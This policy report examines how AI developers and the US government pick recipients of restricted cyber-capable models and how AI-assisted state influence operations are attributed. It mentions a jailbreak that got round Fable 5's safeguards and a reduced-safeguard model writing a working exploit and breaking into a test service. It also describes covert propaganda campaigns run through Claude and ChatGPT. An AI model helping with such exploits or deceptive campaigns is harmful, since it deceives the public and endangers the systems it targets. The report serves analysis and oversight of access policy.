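# Criteria for trusting states and other actors with restricted AI models

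## What is controlled access, and why does a recipient's past conduct matter?

Under controlled access, the holder of an AI model decides who may use it, in what form and on what conditions. The models concerned are generative, meaning that they produce new text, code or images on request after training on very large amounts of such material. Companies offer most of these models to anyone who signs up, but restrict access to some. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release.

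A restricted model is one available only to chosen recipients, or a version of a public model with fewer safeguards. The gatekeeper is whoever decides on access, usually the company that built the model. In June 2026, however, the US government first blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and then allowed it for some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The recipient is whoever seeks or holds access, whether a state, one of its agencies, a company or a person.

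A gatekeeper can't observe how a recipient will use a model in the future, but it can look at what the recipient has done before. A state's past conduct may include propaganda and covert campaigns to sway opinion abroad. Gatekeepers have no common rule for how much that should count. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented, with each company making its own as it goes.

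### Forms of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed AI systems on a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open, by how much of the system the developer releases. For choosing recipients, it helps to order systems by how hard it is to obtain access. The usual rule of thumb, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) states as a principle, is that access should narrow as a model's capability and potential for harm grow.

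The loosest form of access is letting people download a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, and the developer cannot see or stop what they do with it, including removing safety filters. Some developers give the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman thinks this is an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully check whether they do, though she grants that it makes sharing harder. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a server, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

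With a public service, the developer keeps the model file, and users send requests through a website or an API, which accepts requests from other programs. The developer can screen requests, cap their number, close accounts and change the rules as it learns, but it knows much less about who the users are.

A service for verified users fills that gap. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Applicants prove who they are, and the safeguards then block fewer of their requests. The developer therefore knows who is making the requests, but it does not always have access to the requests themselves. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit access for customers whose data it does not retain, and for those who come through another firm's platform, where it can see less about the user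 and their purpose.

A still more restricted level of access gives recipients a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three versions. When a user asked for a working attack on a published software flaw, ordinary GPT‑5.5 refused, while the version for verified users wrote the attack and a dummy target to test it on. The version for verified users declined when the user then asked to run the attack against a live machine. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive of the three, built the tool and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI says it did not intend GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5, so the recipient mostly gains permission. The company replaces the missing refusals with stronger verification, monitoring and an approved scope of work, which makes it more important that it has judged the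 recipient correctly.

Early access before release differs from these in its timing. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers and the government together "select trusted partners that will have early access" to certain models, as quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The usual reason for early access is defence. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say in *Beyond Glasswing* that managed access gives defenders a head start, but they think the time will be wasted unless the fixes reach those who need them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use and withdraw access, but a partner will still know about any flaws it has already found with the model.

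The hardest form of access to obtain is installation on a government's own network, often a classified one, where the developer may again be unable to see how its model is used. Anthropic filed its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in a lawsuit against the US Department of War, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to the brief, once Claude models run in the department's systems, the company has no access to them, cannot see how officials use them and cannot enforce its own usage policy. The department argued instead that the company might shut the models off at any time, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Both parties had an interest in what they said about the technology. But even if Anthropic could interfere with the models, it would not necessarily be able to see their daily use. If its account of what it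 can see is right, the most selective form of access leaves a developer knowing about as little about how its model is used as a public download does, so it has to decide whether to trust the recipient beforehand.

### Where the idea came from

In an early case of controlled access, OpenAI announced GPT‑2 in February 2019 but declined to publish it, partly for fear of propaganda. OpenAI had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked posts in bulk and spam as the uses that worried the company. OpenAI also argued there that such technologies were making disinformation campaigns cheaper to wage.

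OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, and in May it settled on two mechanisms. Under staged release, it would put out larger versions one at a time, pausing after each to see how people used it. Under partnership-based sharing, it would give the two largest versions early to outside partners in AI and security, who were chosen recipients in the sense used here. In the post, OpenAI explains at length what it weighed in deciding which size to release. On its choice of partners, it says only that they were working to prepare society for large language models.

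Research with GPT‑2 gave some grounds for the worry. OpenAI reported after six months that, in a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, 72 per cent of one group found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, after further training on them. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November 2019.

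That is weak evidence on whether withholding the model helped. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and planned to release it. A propagandist running a private copy would have had no reason to contact OpenAI, which conceded that it could not know of every threat.

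*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) offered a fuller theory three years later. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who controls only the file cannot allow good uses while preventing bad ones, however much or little information it releases. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer also cannot take back a published file, and anyone who receives it can pass it on.

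He proposes that developers let others use a model without giving them the model file. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may do what with the model, either through limits built into the software or by vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. By this standard, the staged release of GPT‑2 was not structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at harmful and harmless tasks alike, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely.

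One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies can set the rules these companies apply, just as shopkeepers must follow the law on under-age drinking. He also questions whether publishing a model spreads power. Each user can do as they like with a published model but has no say over what others do with it, and "democratisation" in politics means having a say. The weak also do not gain the most from free availability, since an employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane adds that whoever controls access could even use it against the powerful, by refusing governments that want AI for political repression.

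The distinction between a freedom and a say seems right, and so does the point about surveillance. The appeal to outside rules is weaker because it depends on someone disinterested writing them, and governments in 2026 both make rules and apply for access. A company that refuses a government access because of its record may also be regulated by that government. RUSI points out that the US government's threshold for which models it previews is secret, so nobody outside can check it.

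### What a propaganda record can and cannot show

Propaganda is communication designed to move opinion in its sponsor's interest, whether open or covert, true or false. A defence ministry's recruitment film is propaganda even if it carries the ministry's name and all its footage is genuine. An information operation is an organised effort to influence opinion that hides or misstates who is behind it. For example, the ministry might pay a firm to run hundreds of accounts posing as farmers in a neighbouring country. Attribution is a finding, made with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular actor was responsible for an operation. Investigators might trace the farmers' accounts to the firm with high confidence but to the ministry with only moderate confidence. An actor's record is the documented part of its past conduct. If the ministry ran five such operations and researchers wrote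 up two, its record contains only those two.

In 2019 a record like that would have been directly relevant, because OpenAI feared mass-produced propaganda. A state known for producing it would have been an obvious recipient to refuse. In 2026 gatekeepers restrict models mainly for their cyber and biological abilities. Under the June order, a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" determines which models the scheme covers, and Anthropic cited hacking as its reason for withholding Mythos. The state with the false farmers has shown that it will deceive a foreign public, but not that it would use a model to break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen.

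Anyone who wants to count the record therefore has to explain why it bears on access. One possible reason is that controlled access depends on recipients being honest about who they are and keeping to terms of use, and a network of false accounts on a social platform typically breaks similar terms. This argument applies to information operations but not to open propaganda, which doesn't hide its source. Another possible reason is that the people who run influence campaigns also run cyberattacks, or answer to the same officials. That is a factual claim about particular agencies and needs to be checked for each state. Both arguments are weaker if most applicants have run such operations, because the record then does little to distinguish them.

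Wrongful refusals also do harm. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the restrictions on Anthropic's models risk wasting a brief chance to harden American networks, and that as many defenders as possible should have such tools even if some malicious actors get them too. On that view, a gatekeeper who refuses a harmless recipient because of a weak inference from old propaganda weakens defence and adds little safety.

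### Three doubts about a recipient

A gatekeeper may doubt a recipient's intentions, its ability to keep access secure, or its control over its own agencies. People tend to treat all three as a single question of "trust", but the same record of past conduct can be strong evidence about one and nearly useless for judging another.

When people ask whether a recipient can be trusted, most have its intentions in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, along with monitoring and protecting weights from theft, so that a bad actor has fewer openings. A documented covert operation is fairly direct evidence of a recipient's intentions if the recipient ordered it and the same people are still in charge. But intentions can also change without bad faith. According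 to Anthropic, the Department of War used Claude without objecting to terms that broadly ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, then in September 2025 began to insist on "all lawful uses". The department made this demand openly in a contract negotiation, and searching its past for covert operations would not have helped predict it.

Competence matters separately from intent, because a well-meaning recipient can still lose control of its access, for example when staff share passwords or thieves steal them. RUSI (2026) held workshops to map the security risks of each type of access given to outside evaluators, who test developers' models at their invitation. OpenAI requires individual users of its most permissive cyber models to have logins that resist phishing, which guards against theft whatever the user's intentions. The relevant record is the recipient's history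 of breaches, leaks and diversion, meaning the passing of access to someone the gatekeeper did not approve. A record of propaganda is of little use for judging competence and might even mislead, since a service that is good at hiding its own operations may also be good at guarding a password.

A gatekeeper may also doubt whether a state can control who uses the model. A state applies through one body, say a cyber-defence agency, and other bodies may want what that agency gets. Governments do not always act as one. In May 2026 the Trump administration was defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a risk while trying to work out how it could adopt Mythos, Axios reported. When judging a state's control, who ran a past operation matters more than what the operation said. If the ministry ran the farmers' accounts on the leadership's orders, they are a reason to doubt the state's intentions,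 and a gatekeeper might refuse access outright. If an intelligence service ran them without the leadership's knowledge, the problem is the state's control over its own agencies, and it may be enough to limit access to a single agency and monitor for use by anyone else. A gatekeeper cannot choose between these responses if the attribution names only the country.

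## How are recipients of restricted models chosen today?

In 2026, those who control access to restricted models mostly consider a recipient's line of work and how well it protects its own systems. The US government has also considered whether the recipient is American. Neither the companies nor the government has published a criterion that mentions propaganda or information operations. However, some published criteria are broad enough to include a recipient's record of such activity, and the government keeps secret how it chooses trusted partners, so a record may count without outsiders knowing.

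### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic invited the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview, rather than taking applications, under the scheme it announced in April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code.

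In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic". For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

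The damage an attack could do is a good guide to how much access would help, but it doesn't indicate much about whether the recipient would misuse that access. For example, a state-owned telephone company might run code that 100 million people rely on and also answer to an intelligence service that hacks neighbouring countries. It would be an excellent candidate by Anthropic's published test. Anthropic drew up the list itself and may have asked further questions in private, but it has not described any.

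In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which any security team can apply to join. The current edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and both individuals and organisations can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams of at most 25 users that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into that tier without asking them to reapply.

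Applicants first prove who they are. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

The security requirements rise with the tier. Even Defense Access requires a second login step besides a password, and from 15 December 2026 that step must resist phishing. The two higher tiers add company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks, presumably on the people who will use the model. Organisations vouch for these controls themselves.

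Applicants for Red Team Access have to provide some evidence about their past, but only evidence in their favour. A testing firm can offer an accreditation, or public credit for a flaw it recently found. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A government's own red team gives its name, leader and rough size, plus one further item, such as staff certificates or a redacted internal report.

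The published requirements for companies and states include no questions about past break-ins, influence campaigns or sanctions. A government hacking unit with a long history of covert operations could probably produce every item on the government list, because skilled attackers have certificates and test reports too. Anthropic might still refuse the unit, since it warns that having the right evidence does not guarantee approval.

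Anthropic gave more detail about refusals in an earlier edition of the page, from October, also called *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It said an organisation might not get access if its main business was not defence or if Anthropic could not confirm its identity. The company also considered the law where the applicant operates, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them.

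Most of these reasons concern an applicant's situation rather than its history. A firm counts as a risk if the police in its country can demand access to its systems, even if they have never done so. History could still matter in judging the risk of diversion, since the obvious way to estimate that risk is to check whether the applicant has allowed diversion before. The current edition gives applicants better instructions on what to submit, but Anthropic dropped the list of reasons from it, so applicants have less idea of why they might be rejected.

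Conduct counts once a recipient has joined the programme. Anthropic bans election interference, extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees users breaking its policies. The ban on election interference is the closest the programme comes to a rule on propaganda, but it covers only what recipients do with the model, so an applicant that interfered in an election last year by other means has not broken it.

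### OpenAI's programmes

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cyber-defenders, and Trusted Access for Cyber is its rules for deciding who gets access and on what terms. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI weighs identity and "trust verification", risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI does not explain there what trust verification involves, so the phrase could cover an applicant's whole history or only its paperwork.

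Organisations fill in a form, and OpenAI checks an ID and basic business information. The applicant warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any important change. A false answer is a material breach of contract. This gives OpenAI a clear reason to remove an organisation that lied, but only if the lie was about something OpenAI had asked.

One clause in OpenAI's terms for participants depends on past conduct. It bars them from using the service to assist "any sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors". Governments sanction people largely for what they have done, and investigators identify attackers by tracing past attacks. The clause limits whom a participant may help, and OpenAI would presumably reject such an actor if it applied in its own name.

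OpenAI does not specify whose identification counts, so the clause is hard to apply to states. A hacking group that one country has publicly named may work for another country's defence ministry. Sanctions lists also differ between countries, and governments rarely put close allies on them. A gatekeeper that relies on a government's list will tend to treat two states with similar records differently if only one is on bad terms with that government.

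In the latest version of its form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government entity or works directly for one. Approved governments have separate terms, which allow only defensive work for an approved mission and prohibit offensive operations, phishing and sabotage. Contractors may use the access only within the same mission. OpenAI has not published which governments can apply, and a government that has hacked its neighbours could still sign these terms. Nor has OpenAI published how it would tell a defensive mission from a cover for an offensive one.

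### US government rules

The US government first sorted recipients by country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could obtain advanced AI chips, and the weights of the most powerful closed models, with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could get almost none of these chips or weights. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, faced caps on the number of chips. The rule applied to chips and weights, but not to ordinary use of a model over the internet.

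The rule reflected states' past conduct indirectly, because its most restricted group drew on US arms embargoes, which are imposed over such things as wars, weapons programmes and human-rights abuses. The rule also let data-centre operators seek approval individually, and officials would then weigh an operator's record of complying with export controls. That record is narrow, but it bears directly on whether the recipient keeps to the terms on which it gets sensitive technology.

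The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the new Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule burdened American firms and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers "covered frontier models" and does not list any countries. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified cyber tests to decide which models are covered. Developers can then let the government see a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners do.

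The order's clause on trusted partners states only the purpose of early access, which is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Elsewhere in the order, the president tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Like Anthropic's test for Glasswing, this suggests choosing recipients who need protection. The order sets no grounds for disqualifying a recipient, and it expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models.

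Ten days later, on 12 June, the government instead used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Fable 5 was a public model with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a version of it with some of them removed. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), Anthropic shut both models off for all customers because it could not reliably comply with a ban on foreign nationals.

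Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific reason for the directive. It understood that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too.

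Nationality was a poor filter for that concern. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, while the ban covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic as fully as a foreign spy. A rule like this uses no information about what any recipient has done. But officials can apply it overnight, and they may have seen it as a stopgap while they studied the problem.

Two weeks later the government restored access for some recipients. In a letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 100 organisations got access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and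 all were American. Earlier in June about 200 firms, some of them abroad, had been using Mythos through Glasswing. The foreign partners whose code Anthropic had judged important did not qualify for this release, though nobody suggested that they had done anything wrong.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He was describing the model, not its users, and it remains unclear what Anthropic had to change.

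OpenAI also restricted a model, though without a formal order. On 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced its own partial release, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model GPT‑5.6 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). At first, only selected partners in the United States could use a preview, and the government approved each of them. OpenAI expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

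*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people who said that by July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it does not approve AI releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate, because the government can leave a company free to release a model and still ask it to limit the first users to an approved list. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will find such a request hard to refuse, whatever the order says about licensing.

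The administration met the order's August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. People briefed at the White House told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*). It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's 30-day review of a model, officials would keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

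The framework has fairly detailed rules for guarding a model inside the government. Axios found no similar clarity about which partners get the model next, or whether they could include foreign governments. Companies badly want partner status, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders don't know how the administration grants it.

### Allied governments

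In June, at a summit in Evian, France, that began three days after the directive, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the purpose was to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. Membership of an alliance would have been the main qualification. Alliances reflect shared interests but not necessarily trustworthy conduct, because allies also run covert operations and sometimes spy on each other. The talks evidently did not settle who qualifies, since people briefed on the framework in August still could not tell whether a foreign government could qualify.

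US allies do not always get early access to new models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests new models for dangerous abilities, and leading companies had let it do so before release. In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

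A senior official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model, and that it aimed to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Anthropic's June statement raises a small doubt about this account, because the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The US government tested them in the same weeks and may have gone first. If it did, the policy was not new, but outsiders could not have known about it.

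In October the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The press reports mention no British misconduct before the request or British reform before the reversal. The institute's ability to look after a model also seems not to have been at issue. Britain's access changed with American policy while its record stayed the same.

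By December 2026 access rules had loosened for many users. Anthropic offers its newest restricted model, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organisations through two verification programmes, one for security and one for the life sciences. Individual security researchers can also apply, but more of the safeguards stay on for them. Anthropic still reviews each organisation with the US government for the most permissive tier, where misuse would do the most harm. In October it said it was working with officials to make more organisations eligible for that tier, both in the US and abroad.

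### Secrecy

Outsiders don't know which organisations qualify as trusted partners, what evidence the government looks at, whether a record of information operations counts, or whether the government would explain a refusal or hear an appeal. Such a record probably does count in some cases, because officials who work with the NSA have better information than any company about what foreign governments do covertly. But no public evidence shows that they use this information to choose recipients, or that they would apply it equally to rivals and allies.

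There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret. A developer who knew which tasks the NSA uses and what score triggers a review could train a model to fall just short. A hostile state could use the same details to learn which attacks worry the government most. The reasons for individual refusals can also need to be kept secret. If officials turn down a firm because an intercepted message links it to a foreign hacking group, explaining the refusal may let the group find out how they knew. A government may also have diplomatic reasons not to rank other countries openly, as the reaction to the Diffusion Rule's second tier suggests.

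These arguments support keeping tests, sources and rankings secret, but they do little to justify hiding the criteria themselves. The executive order classifies the testing process but doesn't require the choice of partners to be classified. Anthropic's October list named factors such as diversion and compelled access without revealing the company's thresholds, and the government could do the same. Applicants might misrepresent themselves to meet published criteria, but this is harder when the criteria rest on outside evidence, such as a record of past breaches, than when they rest on applicants' descriptions of their own plans.

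Secrecy also harms competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that large companies have read it while officials largely left out open-source developers. Those developers may lose less than the complaint implies, since the framework excludes open models. A small company with a closed model loses more, because it has to guess whether the rules will cover its next release. The White House had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

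Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in arguing this, having just lost two products. Its argument also applies to choosing recipients, as does RUSI's complaint about the secret threshold for models. Secret criteria also cannot improve anyone's behaviour, because a state that does not know its covert campaigns count against it will not stop them in order to gain access.

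| Scheme | Who decides | Published criteria | Is a record of conduct among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic | Harm that an attack on the recipient's code could do; security requirements | No |
| Cyber Verification Program, as enlarged in October 2026 | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Identity, type of security work, security controls, professional credentials | Only evidence in the applicant's favour; misuse inside the programme can end access |
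| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity and "trust verification", risk, intended use, benefit to cybersecurity | Not expressly; users may not help sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Country group; for some data-centre operators, an individual review | Indirectly, through arms embargoes and records of export compliance |
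| Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | US government and developers together | Only a purpose in the order; framework unpublished | Not in the order; unknown for the framework |
| Directive of 12 June 2026 | US government | Nationality | No |
| Partial release of Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | None beyond "trusted partners"; in practice, US defenders and infrastructure providers | Unknown |
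| GPT‑5.6 preview, June 2026 | OpenAI, with US government approval of partners | None; US only | Unknown |
| G7 access plan, June 2026 | Under discussion among leaders | None | Unknown |
| Early testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Developers; the US government asked them to hold back in September 2026 and reversed this in October | None; a US official cited American review first | Not in the reasons given |

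## How are state information operations documented, and how sure can attribution be?

A gatekeeper weighing a state's information operations has to rely largely on other people's investigations. AI companies, social media platforms, journalists with leaked files, prosecutors, intelligence agencies and academics all document such operations, but each sees a different part. A platform may find 300 false accounts without learning who paid for them. A prosecutor with the payment records may know little about who read the posts.

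Attribution usually proceeds in steps. Investigators first show that a set of accounts belongs together, perhaps because the accounts publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other. They then try to establish which country the operators work from, which organisation employs them, and whether a government owns, pays or directs that organisation. The evidence tends to get weaker at each step. Suppose an investigator is 90 per cent sure of the country, 90 per cent sure of the organisation if the country is right, and 90 per cent sure of the government's role if the organisation is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. An investigator can therefore be nearly certain that an operation was deceptive and came from Russia, but much less sure that the Russian state ordered it.

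### AI companies' threat reports

AI companies can observe operators as they work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a social media site usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while people are still choosing targets and writing the material. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it and has to rely on public sources to learn what happened next. Outsiders can look up the published articles and posts, but they can't see the prompts and account data that link them to an operator.

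OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose accounts the company had banned. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. They used VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI does not serve Russia. They also ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

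But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. In one report, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and after a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

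OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. OpenAI had not disrupted an operation at that level before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The press stories are public, but they don't prove who emailed the schools. OpenAI warned against taking the operators' claims at face value, since they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

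Language and apparent location tie Dark Clark to a country. The operators' reports to a superior show that somebody was managing the work, but a private contractor's staff would write such reports too. The best lead to the Russian state is a possible link to Politology, also called La Compania, a network that grew out of the operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to leaked documents, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) now runs it. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists the connections that OpenAI found. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for work previously linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind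 both Dark Clark and Politology. Its caution seems right, because operators who take credit for other people's work may have done so here too.

The link to a government is even less clear in OpenAI's Iranian case, Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters found some of them. NPR identified the American site Daily Kos, where one persona had posted in an open community section, and the British-based Middle East Monitor. NBC News reported that Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the personas. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* examines one of the personas. Outsiders could therefore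 check the deception, but they could not check who was behind it.

The operators wrote mainly in Persian and seemed to connect from Iran. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or its client. The client may well have been part of the Iranian state, but it could also have been a political faction or a wealthy sympathiser. A gatekeeper who added this case to the government's record would be guessing at who the client was, which is the most important fact.

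Anthropic went further in a case involving the United Arab Emirates. One user gave Claude a persona called Deadshot and a standing instruction file that described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The user ran about 300 false influencer accounts and created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a Sudanese human-rights group and making sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. The case also included files on members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

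Anthropic linked all this "with high confidence" to UAE government officials. Its main published evidence is that the instruction file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work and that the user paid for the network of accounts. The aims also match the UAE's interests. But a contractor hoping for business might also address a dossier to a minister, so the named recipients do not prove that anyone in government ordered the work. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it kept private, which would explain its confidence. It was less sure what the operation achieved. In its overview, it says ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session of the council, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The council meets in public, so anyone with the two names could check.

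More of the evidence is public in Anthropic's case against three Iranian propaganda institutions, one of them under the culture ministry. The users repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude, and their documents carried official branding. Public sources corroborated the positions of some of the people involved. This evidence connects the activity to particular state bodies, whereas the evidence in Bogus Bylines points only to a country and probably a contractor.

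Of the nine influence cases that Anthropic described, four lead to governments: two to Russia's, one to Iran's and one to the UAE's. The others lead to firms in France and Turkey, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, and domestic operators in Bangladesh and Kenya. Articles from the French firm's network tended to support the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network. A gatekeeper who attributed operations to whoever benefits from them would have held this one against Congo's government.

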